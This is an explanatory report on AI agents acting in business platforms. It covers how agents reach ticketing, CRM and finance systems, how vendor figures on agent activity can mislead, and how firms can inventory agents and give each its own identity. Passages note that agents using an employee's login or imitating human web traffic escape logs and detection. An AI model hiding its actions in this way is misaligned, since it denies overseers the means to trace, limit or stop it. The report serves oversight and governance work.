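# AI agents as users of business software: how much they do, and how to oversee what they do

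## What it means for an AI agent to use business software

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions in other software to reach a goal. Customer service departments also call their human staff "agents", but in this report the word always means a program. Companies now connect agents to their business platforms, the software services employees use to keep records and do work such as answering complaints, storing contracts and paying suppliers. An agent connected to a platform can look up records and, in many cases, change them.

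The ability to act in other systems separates an agent from a chatbot. If a chatbot misreads a contract, it gives a wrong answer that a person may or may not act on, whereas an agent that misreads it may pay out a refund. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank tried out ten agent products. The bank reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that work out a sequence of actions on their own and whose actions "invoke other systems and change their state". Errors made by these systems spread into records and into the decisions people later base on them.

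*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used similar criteria in its survey of 30 prominent products, which was based on public documents. Each product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely worded instructions. Thirteen were enterprise workflow agents, which companies set up to do business tasks.

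### Platforms made for people

A ticketing platform holds requests for help. Each ticket contains the original message, the replies, a status and the name of whoever is handling it. A customer relationship management (CRM) platform holds what a company knows about its customers, including contacts, past dealings and often contracts. A finance system holds invoices, payments and the ledger in which the company classifies what it earns and spends. Many companies run their finances inside an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which also covers purchasing and stock.

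A single task often involves several of these systems. Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, someone must confirm that the prices match the contract, that the goods arrived, that nobody has already paid the invoice and that each line goes to the right account, as the head of the software firm Ottimate explains in TechRadar's *What it takes to move enterprise AI beyond the chatbot*. In customer service, an employee uses an average of four to ten systems during one customer contact, according to destinationCRM's *How AI Orchestration Is Reshaping Enterprise Software*, a trade article in favour of agents. The employee carries the information from one system to the next.

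Designers built business software platforms around a human user, as their access rules show most clearly. The usual scheme is role-based access control, which the US standards institute NIST calls the predominant model for advanced access control on its project page *Role Based Access Control RBAC*. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as billing clerk, and assigns people to the role. A person who logs in opens a session and receives the permissions of the roles active in it. These permissions can be narrow. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) give the example of a role that may credit an account but not debit it.

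The same article defines a user as a human being, as does *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001). Both mention that "intelligent autonomous agents" could count as users, but leave them out for simplicity. The rest of the scheme depends on this definition. A role is a job function with authority and responsibility attached, and each session belongs to one user. A company may bar its billing clerk from also serving as accounts receivable clerk, so that a fraud or major error would require collusion between two people, preferably with different skills or interests. The 2001 proposal does not cover the case where one agent works for both clerks.

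The screen is also designed for people. Menus and forms guide employees as they learn the software, and a warning box may stop a clerk who is about to do something unusual. An agent that bypasses the screen doesn't see these warnings, but any rule that the platform itself enforces still applies.

### The disputed invoice

In this invented case, a customer writes to its software supplier to dispute a $4,800 invoice. The invoice charges for 40 licences at $120 each, but the customer says it agreed to pay for 30. The message becomes a ticket. An AI agent reads the ticket, opens the customer's contract in the CRM, finds 30 licences there, and issues a $1,200 credit in the finance system for the ten extra licences. The credit reduces the amount owed to $3,600.

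Here the supplier is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. Other companies may have provided the agent, its language model and each of the three platforms.

### Four ways in

The agent could reach these platforms in four ways, and it need not use the same one for each.

An AI agent can operate business software through the screen, as a clerk would. The agent receives a screenshot or a text outline of the page, selects a button or field, clicks or types, and receives the changed page. OpenAI's Dots, announced in September 2026, can do this. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, according to *The Integration of Autonomy*, from the newsletter AI Central. An agent that works through the screen doesn't need a special connection from the software's maker, but it can be hard to tell from a person. Staufer and colleagues found six products whose web traffic imitates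 an ordinary human visitor's.

An agent can also work with a platform more directly through its application programming interface (API), a set of addresses to which other programs can send requests to read or change the platform's records. Instead of filling in the credit form, the agent sends the finance system a short structured message with the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary programs use APIs in the same way, except that a programmer wrote their requests in advance, while the agent writes its own as it works.

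The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in late 2024 and later donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to TechRadar's *How context-aware agents and open protocols drive real-world success in enterprise AI*. Under the official MCP specification, an application that contains the language model (the host) connects through a client to a server, which offers tools, or functions that the model can call. A CRM's server might offer one tool for finding a contract and another for updating a contact. These tools often call the platform's API, but the agent gets a list of named operations, and developers don't have to build a separate connector for every pairing of agent and platform. Twenty of the 30 products in the 2025 index support MCP. The specification also requires hosts to obtain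 a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this, which leaves the job to whoever builds the application.

Finally, the agent may be built into the platform. HubSpot, which sells a CRM, offers Breeze agents that customers configure by filling in templates. Salesforce offers Agentforce, and its messaging service Slack has an agent called Slackbot, which TechTarget's *The AI handshake* describes as a "super agent" that routes employees' requests to more specialised agents. A built-in agent spares the deployer much of the integration work. But the deployer still cannot inspect the underlying model, and the platform's maker cannot foresee every way customers will use the agent.

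These routes overlap. Salesforce's AIforce, also announced in September 2026, makes the whole platform available through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands, and AI Central reports that the browser screen becomes optional.

How an agent connects to business software affects how much it can do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the routes on 729 tasks in ServiceNow (IT tickets), GitLab (program code) and ERPNext (an ERP system), using the same four language models on each route. Agents restricted to ready-made MCP tools completed 33 to 39 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents operating the screen completed 69 to 80 per cent. Agents that wrote code and called the API directly completed 73 to 79 per cent, at less than half the cost of using the screen. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which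 sells one of the platforms tested, and they caution that the poor MCP results reflect the tool sets they used, not the MCP standard. Agents completed fewer than one in five ServiceNow tasks with 83 mostly narrow tools, but more than half of the ERPNext tasks with seven general-purpose tools.

One of the tasks, ordering an iPad Pro from a company catalogue, shows why an agent's route into the software also matters to whoever oversees it. The agent with MCP tools found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead, which failed the task and left a new record behind. The agent with direct API access sent requests to wrong addresses, received errors, tried other addresses and completed the order. It succeeded because it was free to try things, but that freedom also makes it hard for a deployer to list in advance what the agent might attempt. Such a list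 is easier to write for an agent with a few narrow tools, because the tools largely define what it can do.

### Fixed steps and chosen steps

Businesses automated work in these platforms long before language models. A script runs commands that a programmer wrote beforehand. In robotic process automation (RPA), a software robot imitates a person's clicks and keystrokes according to fixed rules. Ali and colleagues place such robots and agents on one continuum, according to how much of a task the designers settle in advance and how much they leave to the system while it runs. A robot repeats the same steps on the same input, and it breaks when someone moves a button. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experimental comparison in healthcare, reports from earlier research that robots need frequent reconfiguration because web pages change, while agents adapt better but may cost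 more to run on a large scale.

A script could settle the disputed invoice if the customer picked "wrong quantity" from a menu and the CRM stored the number of licences in a fixed field. An agent could also settle it if the customer sent a rambling email and the contract was a scanned letter, and it might look for a later amendment. The agent is less predictable, though. A reviewer can read every step of a script before anyone runs it, but an agent's steps are set only during the run and may differ on a second run of the same ticket.

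Few real systems sit at either end. Most deployments Ali and colleagues observed were workflows with a fixed order of steps, some of which a language model handled. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established RPA products that now include agents as building blocks, for example to draft replies to customer emails or pass messages to the right employee. TechRadar quotes the Forrester analyst Meng Liu as saying that "agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not." A product's label is therefore a poor guide to its autonomy. A workflow that always goes from ticket to contract to credit, and uses the model only to read the contract, is much easier to check than an agent with a general instruction to resolve billing disputes.

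### Who starts the agent

Suppose a billing clerk opens the customer's ticket, asks the agent to check the contract and watches it work. The clerk can stop the agent before the credit goes through, and is clearly the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

Now suppose the ticket's arrival starts the agent. Nobody is watching, and the principal is the supplier as a company, perhaps represented by an employee who set up the trigger months ago. Staufer and colleagues identified six products that can run this way after an event such as a new email or a database change, with no person involved during the task. In HubSpot's Breeze, actions require a person's approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without it. A Microsoft executive writing in Fortune (2025) described agents that run continuously and "escalate to people when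 needed". The agent, or a rule somebody wrote for it, then determines whether and when a person hears about a case. The customer's message also leads to a change in the finance system, where the customer has no account.

Plenty of use falls in between, with an employee who starts an agent and then turns to other work.

### What the credit leaves unsettled

The finance system now shows a credit of $1,200. It might list the credit under the clerk's name, the agent's own account, or an account that several programs share, and an auditor would draw a different conclusion about who acted in each case. The agent needed only to read one contract and correct one invoice, but its access may well have extended to every contract in the CRM and to credits of any size. Perhaps a person should have confirmed the credit first, or perhaps only a larger credit, such as $12,000, should need confirmation.

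The evidence is also spread across systems. The ticketing platform holds the complaint, the CRM may hold a note that the contract was opened, and the finance system holds the credit, but these records may not be linked. Suppose the customer had signed an amendment for ten more licences and the agent missed it. The invoice was then correct, and the supplier has given away $1,200. The clerk, the employee who set up the agent, the head of billing and the company that sold the agent could each blame one of the others.

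### A claim to be tested

How pressing these matters are depends on how much work agents do. Microsoft wrote in a 2026 article that agents are "becoming the primary operators of enterprise software" and that the assumption of a human primary user "no longer holds". Sandle (2026) makes a more cautious claim in the press article *Enterprise software is becoming invisible as AI agents take over the interface*, writing that familiar applications may retreat into the background by 2027.

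Microsoft sells the kind of agents it describes, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The article promotes its agent Copilot Cowork, and in May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that Microsoft 365 E7, a plan tied to its Copilot and Agent 365 products, was generally available. This interest does not make the claim false, but the article offers little evidence for it. Its main example is a finance manager at Microsoft who answered emails and took calls while Copilot rearranged a spreadsheet and then audited it for errors. The manager set the goal, corrected the first attempt and planted errors to test the result. One employee directing an agent cannot show who operates most business software. According to the article, agents also wrote almost all of Copilot Cowork, but that concerns how Microsoft makes software, not who uses it. When Microsoft made related predictions in 2025, GeekWire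 pointed to its "vested business interest" and observed that most agents at the time handled only narrow tasks.

The article also doesn't give a unit for measuring whether agents are "primary operators." To issue one credit, an agent might read thirty records and change one. Counting requests to the platform would make that agent look very busy, while counting completed credits would show it doing the same amount of work as a clerk who issued the credit by hand.

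## Counting how much of the activity comes from agents

The share of activity that comes from agents depends on what one counts. Suppose the supplier with the disputed invoice has 200 employees and ten agents with accounts on its platforms. The table shows an invented day at this firm and, for simplicity, leaves out ordinary programs such as scripts.

| Unit | Whole firm | Agents | Agents' share |
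|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| Calls to the platforms | 20,000 | 14,000 | 70% |
| Record changes | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Tickets closed | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Agents generate 70 per cent of the activity here, but 95 per cent of the users are people, so a company selling agents and a sceptic could each truthfully cite a figure that supports their case.

The shares differ because an agent's account makes 1,400 calls in the day while an employee's makes 30, and because agents make seven calls for every record they change while employees make two. An agent has to look up things that an experienced clerk remembers, and it may retry a failed request several times, as the agent that ordered the iPad did. Call counts are useful for planning server capacity, but they are a poor measure of work because an inefficient agent can make more calls than an efficient one doing the same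 job.

Record changes matter more for oversight, because somebody may later have to explain or reverse them. But marking a ticket "in progress" and issuing a $1,200 credit each count as one change. Closed tickets are the closest measure of finished work, but the firm may well give its agents the easy ones, and a dissatisfied customer can reopen a ticket the next day. Shared work is also miscounted. If an agent reads the contract and drafts the credit, and a clerk then approves it and closes the ticket, the whole ticket is counted as the clerk's work.

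### How logs reveal agents and miss them

Platforms typically log the time, account and operation for each request. An administrator can pick out an agent's requests if the agent has its own account, uses a credential issued to its application, or sends the requests through an MCP server. Coding agents often leave further traces, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a change.

Even so, some agents are easier to count than others. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks agents' pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project's code, in public projects on the code platform GitHub. The index has exact counts for Copilot, Jules and Devin, which work through their own bots or workflows. It can count Claude Code, Cursor and Codex only through the attribution they declare, so their figures are estimates. Claude Code is by far the most active agent in the index, so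 most of the total is also an estimate.

On a business platform, an agent isn't counted as an agent when it uses a person's login. If a billing clerk lets an agent work in the clerk's own browser, the finance system logs the credit under the clerk's name. The six products whose web traffic imitates a human visitor's are even harder to detect. Suppose that agents working under employees' logins made 600 of the 3,000 record changes that our invented firm attributes to people. Agents then made 2,600 of the 5,000 changes, or 52 per cent, although the firm's records still show people making most of them.

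Counts can also be too high if an analyst attributes to an agent all the ordinary automation that one of its actions sets off, which may be a great deal. For instance, when someone sends new code to GitHub (a "push"), testing and scanning programs read it repeatedly. Each push can generate thousands of additional reads, according to Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. Those programs follow fixed rules and would do the same after a push by a person.

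### What a bill counts

Customers who pay for agents by use get a count with every invoice. CustomerThink's *The Illusion of Value*, an article critical of Salesforce's metrics, reports that the company has offered its agents at $2 per conversation and at $0.10 per action, paid in "Flex Credits". At those prices, our invented firm would pay $600 for its 300 tickets if each took one conversation, or $200 for its 2,000 record changes if each were one action. An advantage of such a count is that the customer has a reason to check it.

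But Salesforce also sells licences, starting at $125 per user per month, that don't meter agents. Salesforce's *Billing Considerations for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that employees with certain per-user licences can use this agent without consuming credits, while customers on the consumption plan pay credits for the same features. The same work therefore appears only on the bills of customers who pay by consumption.

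Pricing that Salesforce announced in December 2026 may make the gap more systematic. Eligible editions include capacity for personal agents that act for one user, whereas customers pay in Flex Credits for agents that work across an organisation, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, a machine-written summary. If that is right, the credits on a bill will mostly reflect agents that serve the whole firm and omit many that employees direct themselves. Flex Credit consumption grew by nearly 150 per cent in one quarter, according to the same summary, but some of that growth could come from customers changing plans, so it isn't a reliable measure of growth in agents' work.

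### Salesforce's work units

Salesforce reports its agents' activity in agentic work units. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines the unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", but its examples are smaller than most people would expect of a task. Processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning and using a tool all count. The agent that settled the disputed invoice might have produced four units: one for the prompt, one for the reasoning, one for opening the contract and one for issuing the credit. A clerk who did the same job by hand would have produced none, because the unit exists only for agents. The number of work units therefore cannot show what share of a platform's activity comes from agents.

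The second edition of the Agentic Enterprise Index, in which Salesforce describes how a group of its customers use agents, puts the output of the company's Agentforce agents at 734 million units "as of April 2026", growing by 15 per cent a month. The index doesn't specify whether this is a monthly figure or a running total, but it is very unlikely to be monthly. At 15 per cent monthly growth, 734 million units in April would imply about 638 million in March and 555 million in February, or 1.9 billion over the three months. Salesforce reported only 1.6 billion for that period, across both Agentforce and Slack. The 734 million could be the total for the quarter or a running total for some set of Agentforce agents, but it can't be the company's overall running total, which had already reached 3.8 billion.

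The growth rate has a similar problem. Fifteen per cent a month compounds to about 52 per cent a quarter, while the company's total grew by 111 per cent in the quarter to April. Slack probably accounts for much of the difference, because units from its AI features grew by 347 per cent. Agents that serve customers produced 232 million units in that quarter, about a seventh of the total. Much of the rest came from agents that help employees, for example by answering questions in Slack.

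The later results continue the series:

| Quarter ending | Units in the quarter | Running total | What Salesforce includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 billion | Agentforce and Slack |
| 31 July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 7.0 billion | Agentforce and Slack |
| 31 October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 15.2 billion | The Salesforce platform, now with Fin and Qualified |

Salesforce published the July figures in August (Salesforce, 2026) and the October figures in a December press release (Salesforce, 2026). Reported output more than doubled again between July and October, but the October count was widened to include Fin and Qualified, two agent products Salesforce had acquired. The running total rose by 8.2 billion units in a quarter that produced 7.2 billion, and the extra billion is probably work that the newly included agents did before that quarter. Usage has clearly grown,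 but these figures can't separate growth in existing customers' use from growth by acquisition.

Estimating agents' share of activity requires a figure for all activity on the platform. CRN's *Salesforce Q1 Earnings* reports that Salesforce's core products handled nearly one trillion API calls in the quarter to April. The 1.6 billion work units equal about 0.16 per cent of that number. The comparison is rough, because one unit may involve several calls or none, and the count of units excludes other companies' agents. But even if every unit had caused ten calls, Salesforce's own agents would have accounted for only about 1.6 per cent of the total.

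A large part of the other 98 per cent is likely to come from ordinary programs rather than people. These programs copy records between systems, send scheduled messages and update reports, and they are easy to forget when a vendor contrasts "agents" with "people".

Salesforce has also reported growth in use by agents that reach its platform from outside. In August 2026, chief executive Marc Benioff told investors that agents' use of the company's applications through MCP and typed commands had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). In its December results, the company reported that weekly calls to its MCP servers had grown more than sixfold in a further quarter. It gave no starting figure for either increase.

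CRN reported in May that Headless 360, the product that opens the platform to outside agents, had processed 4.5 million MCP calls since its launch in April. If that is a rough starting point, two sixfold rises would multiply it by 36, to about 160 million. This estimate is only an order of magnitude, because the two rises measured slightly different things, but it would still be less than 0.02 per cent of a trillion. Outside agents may also use the ordinary API, where these figures don't separate them from other programs. The sixfold rises do show that use of a new route into the platform is growing quickly from a small start.

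Salesforce has an interest in all these numbers because it sells agents, and it published the numbers while investors worried that AI would make its software unnecessary. CRN quotes the bank KeyBanc's complaint that the work unit figures were less impressive than they might have been because Salesforce hadn't provided earlier figures for comparison.

Finished customer cases would be a better unit, and Salesforce comes close to reporting them. Its index shows that the share of customer service sessions handled by agents rose more than 170-fold over five quarters. Without the starting share, this increase hardly shows whether agents or people handle most sessions. The starting share must have been below 0.6 per cent, or the current share would exceed 100 per cent. A starting share of 0.1 per cent would mean that agents now handle about 17 per cent of sessions, while 0.5 per cent would mean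 about 85 per cent.

### Pull requests on GitHub

GitHub, where developers store code and review changes to it, reports both the share and the number of pull requests drafted by agents in its annual *Octoverse* (2026), published in October. Agents drafted 17 per cent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 per cent in September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the report. They drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub left out spam, its own staff and any bots it could identify, so the figures should exclude most ordinary automation.

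GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells the coding agent Copilot, so it too has an interest in showing that developers use agents heavily. It can also see more of the activity on its platform than outsiders can, including activity in private projects.

Pull requests not attributed to agents may have risen by as much as 80 per cent between March and September. If the 110 million attributed to agents in September were at least 40 per cent of the total, then the total was at most 275 million, of which up to 165 million showed no sign of an agent. The same calculation for March gives about 90 million. Developers may have submitted far more of their own work, or many of these pull requests may have come from agents that GitHub failed to recognise, in which case the agents' true share is above 40 per cent.

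GitHub counts a pull request as an agent's if it began with an agent's draft, even though a developer may have asked for the draft, rewritten half of it and decided to submit it. The figure is therefore a good measure of how often agents take part in the work, but not of how often they work alone. In September developers merged 90 per cent of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86 per cent of others. In February the rate for agents' pull requests was 83 per cent, still lower than the rate for others. A higher merge rate could reflect better code, easier tasks or less careful review.

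Counts by outsiders are lower. In the public pull requests that Amplifying sampled up to 27 September 2026, 32.5 per cent carried an agent's mark. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at one million repositories (project folders) of important open-source software and found agents named as co-authors on 10 per cent of pull requests in May, up from 2 per cent in October 2025. This figure is compatible with GitHub's because AI World's count ends four months earlier, during a steep rise, and maintainers of important open-source software may be more cautious about agents than developers in general. The count also includes only pull requests that name an agent as a co-author, and anyone can delete that line.

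Even figures from the same corporate group can disagree. ETN's Finnish magazine article *Microsoftin data* reports from the first quarter of 2026 that Microsoft's count of pull requests linked to agents rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. GitHub's own count for March 2026 was more than 17 million, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish article that relays reporting by The Information. The sevenfold difference must come from which repositories each count covered or which signs of an agent it recognised. Comparing Microsoft's 2.3 million with GitHub's latest figure would suggest nearly fiftyfold growth, whereas GitHub's own series shows a sixfold rise since March.

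Agents' share of pull requests also varies widely by industry. GitHub sorted a sample of public repositories created since 2022 by industry and found that how often an industry's repositories mentioned AI was a poor guide to how much agents did there. In health care, mining, agriculture and administrative services, more than 40 per cent of the repositories mentioned AI, but agents accounted for less than 3 per cent of pull requests. Construction had the highest agent share of any industry, at about 9 per cent. These shares understate current use because the sample includes several years in which hardly anyone used coding agents.

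### Tokens and Sundays

Companies that supply language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. (These tokens are different from access tokens, the credentials that let a program into a platform.) Token counts are convenient because suppliers record them automatically for every customer, but they overstate agents' activity more than any other unit does.

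At every step, an agent normally has to resend the model its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. A 10,000-token contract carried through 20 steps therefore adds 200,000 tokens to the count, even if the agent only corrects one invoice. *Масштабное исследование GitHub Copilot раскрыло особенности ИИ-агентов в кодинге*, on the Russian site МирТесен, relays an analysis of GitHub Copilot data for June 2026 that covered 13 million sessions, 761 million calls to language models and 95 trillion tokens. That is about 59 model calls and 7.3 million tokens per session, far more than any developer types or reads in one sitting.

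The most direct evidence against agents working largely by themselves is token data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and software for managing company spending. Sunday accounted for 9.8 per cent of its customers' weekly AI tokens in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share would be close to one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. Sunday's share of card transactions, a rough measure of ordinary business activity, was 6.5 per cent. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

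Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI agents for finance teams and tools for controlling AI spending. But a finding that agents rarely work alone does little to advertise them. The short article gives no sample size. Its data are good evidence against a popular picture of large numbers of agents writing software day and night, whether or not anyone is at work.

They are much weaker evidence that people start and supervise the agents. A customer's ticket can trigger an agent, and business customers mostly write on weekdays. Suppose our invented firm gets 1,000 tickets each weekday and 60 on each weekend day, and every ticket starts an agent with no employee involved. Sunday would then account for about 1 per cent of the agents' work, and Ramp's method would wrongly classify the work as human-led.

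A developer who starts an agent's task during working hours may also leave it unsupervised. Copilot's cloud agent works alone once it has a task, so a developer can assign it five tasks on Friday afternoon and go home. Use of the cloud agent grew by 230 per cent in a year, while use of Copilot's chat-based agent grew by 85 per cent, according to @IT's account of the GitHub report.

Weekend work can also grow while its share of total use falls. Sunday's share fell by about a third, so Sunday's token use would still have grown if total use had risen by more than 56 per cent over the same period. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Anthropic's study of agent autonomy likewise found that software engineering made up about half of agents' tool calls.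 The weekly pattern in Ramp's tokens may therefore reflect programmers' habits more than the work of agents in billing or customer service. This may change, since customer support's share of the assigned spending rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October.

The weekly pattern is quite different in public code. From 11 May to 28 October 2026, Amplifying counted only 2.1 per cent fewer agent-marked pull requests on an average weekend day than on an average weekday. An earlier snapshot of Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), covering 11 May to 26 August, put the difference at 10.7 per cent. Unless Amplifying also revised its older data, the average weekend day in September and October must have had roughly 6 per cent more of these pull requests than the average weekday. The index is still in preview, and Amplifying warns that its numbers can change.

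Weekend activity doesn't prove that coding agents have begun to work without people, because hobbyists also write code at weekends. Pull requests by Copilot's agent, which Amplifying associates with business customers, fell by 22.1 per cent on weekend days, while Claude Code's rose slightly. Amplifying interprets such differences as a sign of who the users are. In both Amplifying's data and Ramp's, the day of the week doesn't show who started an agent.

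A firm can measure how much its agents do without a person present if the agents record what started each run. It can also count the tickets that agents closed on a Sunday when no employee logged in.

### Where agents are the main users

Among the platforms with a published share, GitHub comes closest to supporting Microsoft's claim about "primary operators". Agents' measured share of its pull requests was still below half in September 2026, but it had been rising by about four percentage points a month. At that pace it would have passed 50 per cent around the end of the year. Some agents' pull requests can't be identified as theirs, so the true share may have passed 50 per cent earlier.

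Code is an unusually favourable case for agents, however. Developers build the agents, automatic tests catch many mistakes, and a pull request is a proposal that someone can refuse. A finance system has fewer of these protections when an agent posts a credit, so agents' success on GitHub doesn't show that they will soon do most of the work in finance.

In customer service, agents already handle most cases of certain kinds at certain companies. Salesforce (2026) told investors in August that its own help agent had resolved 64 per cent of more than five million conversations without a person. According to the Salesforce index, the jewellery company Pandora's agent deals with 60 per cent of routine support requests at peak times, a figure that leaves out non-routine requests and quieter periods. Both examples are successes chosen by a vendor, and some conversations that ended without a person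 may have done so because the customer gave up. I would be surprised if agents handled as large a share at the typical company.

In Ramp's spending data, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of $10,200. Some agents come with a software licence and might not appear under AI spending. Even so, heavy use of agents seems to be concentrated in a small group of companies, which can dominate the totals for a whole platform.

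Judging by Salesforce's figures, ordinary programs are the largest source of calls to CRM platforms as a whole. The figures don't include agents' share of record changes, which would be more useful to anyone responsible for oversight. None of the counts above measures agents' share of activity in finance systems, where a wrong change can cost money immediately.

Benioff has made a forecast in yet another unit, the number of agents. "In two years, there'll be more agents using Slack than people," he told investors in May 2026. That could easily come true, since users built 250,000 agents on Slack in a single quarter, and an agent that someone creates in an afternoon and never uses again might count as much as an employee who is on Slack all day. The forecast therefore has little value for predicting how much work agents will do, but it deserves more attention as a warning about how many accounts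 and credentials a company will have to track.

A company can have an oversight problem even when agents are in the minority. In the invented firm, agents hold one account in 21, but each agent changes 200 records a day, while each employee changes 15. If someone gives one agent the wrong permissions, the mistake can affect as many records in a day as the same mistake on about 13 employee accounts.

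## Listing the agents and giving each its own identity

An administrator cannot limit or stop an agent without knowing it exists. The ten agents with accounts at the invented firm are easy to find. But an agent that works in a clerk's browser has no account of its own, and a salesperson may have connected a meeting assistant to the CRM without telling anyone. Oversight therefore begins with a list of agents, and each platform then needs a way to recognise them.

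### Finding the agents

Platforms with built-in agents normally list them for administrators. These registries are the easiest place to start an inventory, but each covers only the agents that customers created on that platform.

Access tokens are another way to find outside agents. When an employee connects an outside application to the CRM, the CRM issues it a token that works until it expires or someone revokes it. Administrators can usually see which applications have tokens and who connected them. Agents and ordinary programs look alike there, so someone has to look up the unfamiliar names.

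Network records may show that a laptop regularly contacts a language model supplier, but an employee chatting with a model produces similar traffic. Invoices and company card statements show subscriptions but miss agents included in a licence the firm already has. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about bad habits in agent identity, warns that agents running on employees' own computers make it hard to keep a central register and encourage people to store credentials in local files. Searching those files for credentials can therefore uncover agents as well as security holes.

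An administrator can find unregistered agents by comparing these records with the inventory. Suppose 14 applications hold tokens for the firm's CRM, of which eight are listed agents and four are ordinary programs. The other two might be unregistered agents, and the administrator can ask the employees who connected them. This check misses an agent that uses an employee's login, but the number of calls it makes may reveal it. At the invented firm, where an employee makes about 30 calls a day, a clerk's account that makes 900 needs an explanation.

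Employees have a reason to hide the agents they use if registering them takes weeks or earns a reprimand. For consumer services, NIST argues that the secure option must also be the easy one, or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents. The secure option probably has to be easy at work too.

### What each entry should hold

The security entrepreneur Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends listing every agent with its owner, access and model. A usable entry needs a little more. The one for the agent that settled the disputed invoice might look like this:

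| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of billing |
| Purpose | Correct invoices that charge for more licences than the contract allows |
| Supplier and model | Name of the agent's supplier, and the model version it uses |
| Connected platforms | Ticketing (read, reply), CRM (read contracts), finance (issue credits) |
| Started by | A billing clerk, or a new ticket in the billing queue |
| Credential | Own account, with tokens that last ten minutes |
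| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

The owner is the named person or group in the organisation responsible for the agent's purpose, access and retirement. A specific purpose helps others notice when the agent does something else. The model version belongs in the entry because a new model may handle the same ticket differently, and the owner may want to retest the agent. With an expiry date, a forgotten agent eventually loses its access.

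There is little independent evidence on how many organisations keep such a list. The nearest figures come from Kiteworks, a vendor, which reports that 60 per cent of organisations can't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 55 per cent can't isolate AI systems from the wider network. *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a blog post by Zuplo, another vendor, repeats these figures with a warning about their origin. Neither figure measures how many organisations list their agents. A firm might have a complete list but no means of stopping the agents on it, or be able to stop only the agents it knows about.

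Even a large, neutral survey would struggle to measure this, because respondents can't count agents they don't know about. A firm can test its own list better by searching its records as described above and calculating what share of the agents it finds were already listed. In the CRM example, the share would be eight out of ten if both unknown applications turned out to be agents.

### Whose name appears on the credit

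An inventory tells the firm which agents it has. To connect an agent with a particular change, the platform must also be able to identify the agent when it makes a request. This is authentication, the check on who is asking, and it comes before authorization, the decision about what that party may do. The firm can arrange it in four ways, each of which leaves a different trace of the $1,200 credit:

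| Arrangement | Name the finance system records | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the clerk's login | The clerk | Whether the clerk or the agent issued the credit |
| Several agents share a service account | "Billing automation" | Which agent issued it, and for whom |
| The agent has its own account | The invoice agent | Who asked for it, if anyone did |
| The agent's token names both parties | The invoice agent, for the clerk | Whether the clerk saw the credit before it went through |

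The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the clerk's login, either by giving it the password or by letting it work in a browser where the clerk has already logged in. If the credit turns out to be wrong, the clerk can blame the agent and nobody can prove otherwise. The agent also gets all of the clerk's access, and the firm may have to lock the clerk out to stop it. NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea "in all contexts".

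That seems slightly too strict for an old platform that an agent can reach only through the screen. A clerk who watches the agent fill in a form and then presses the final button is still doing the work in a meaningful sense. The arrangement is hard to defend if the clerk stops watching or the agent can move money.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. If several agents share one, they are separated from employees but not from each other. Suppose the invoice agent shares an account with an agent that pays suppliers. The account must be able to issue credits and make payments, so each agent can do both. If fifty credits turn out to be wrong, the log doesn't show which agent issued them, and disabling the account stops both agents.

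Shared accounts often rely on an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that the key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. Several copies of one agent can reasonably share an account if a separate record shows which copy made each request. Sharing may also be unavoidable on a platform that accepts only one key. In that case, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) suggests putting a gateway in front of the platform to identify each agent, log the request and then add the shared key.

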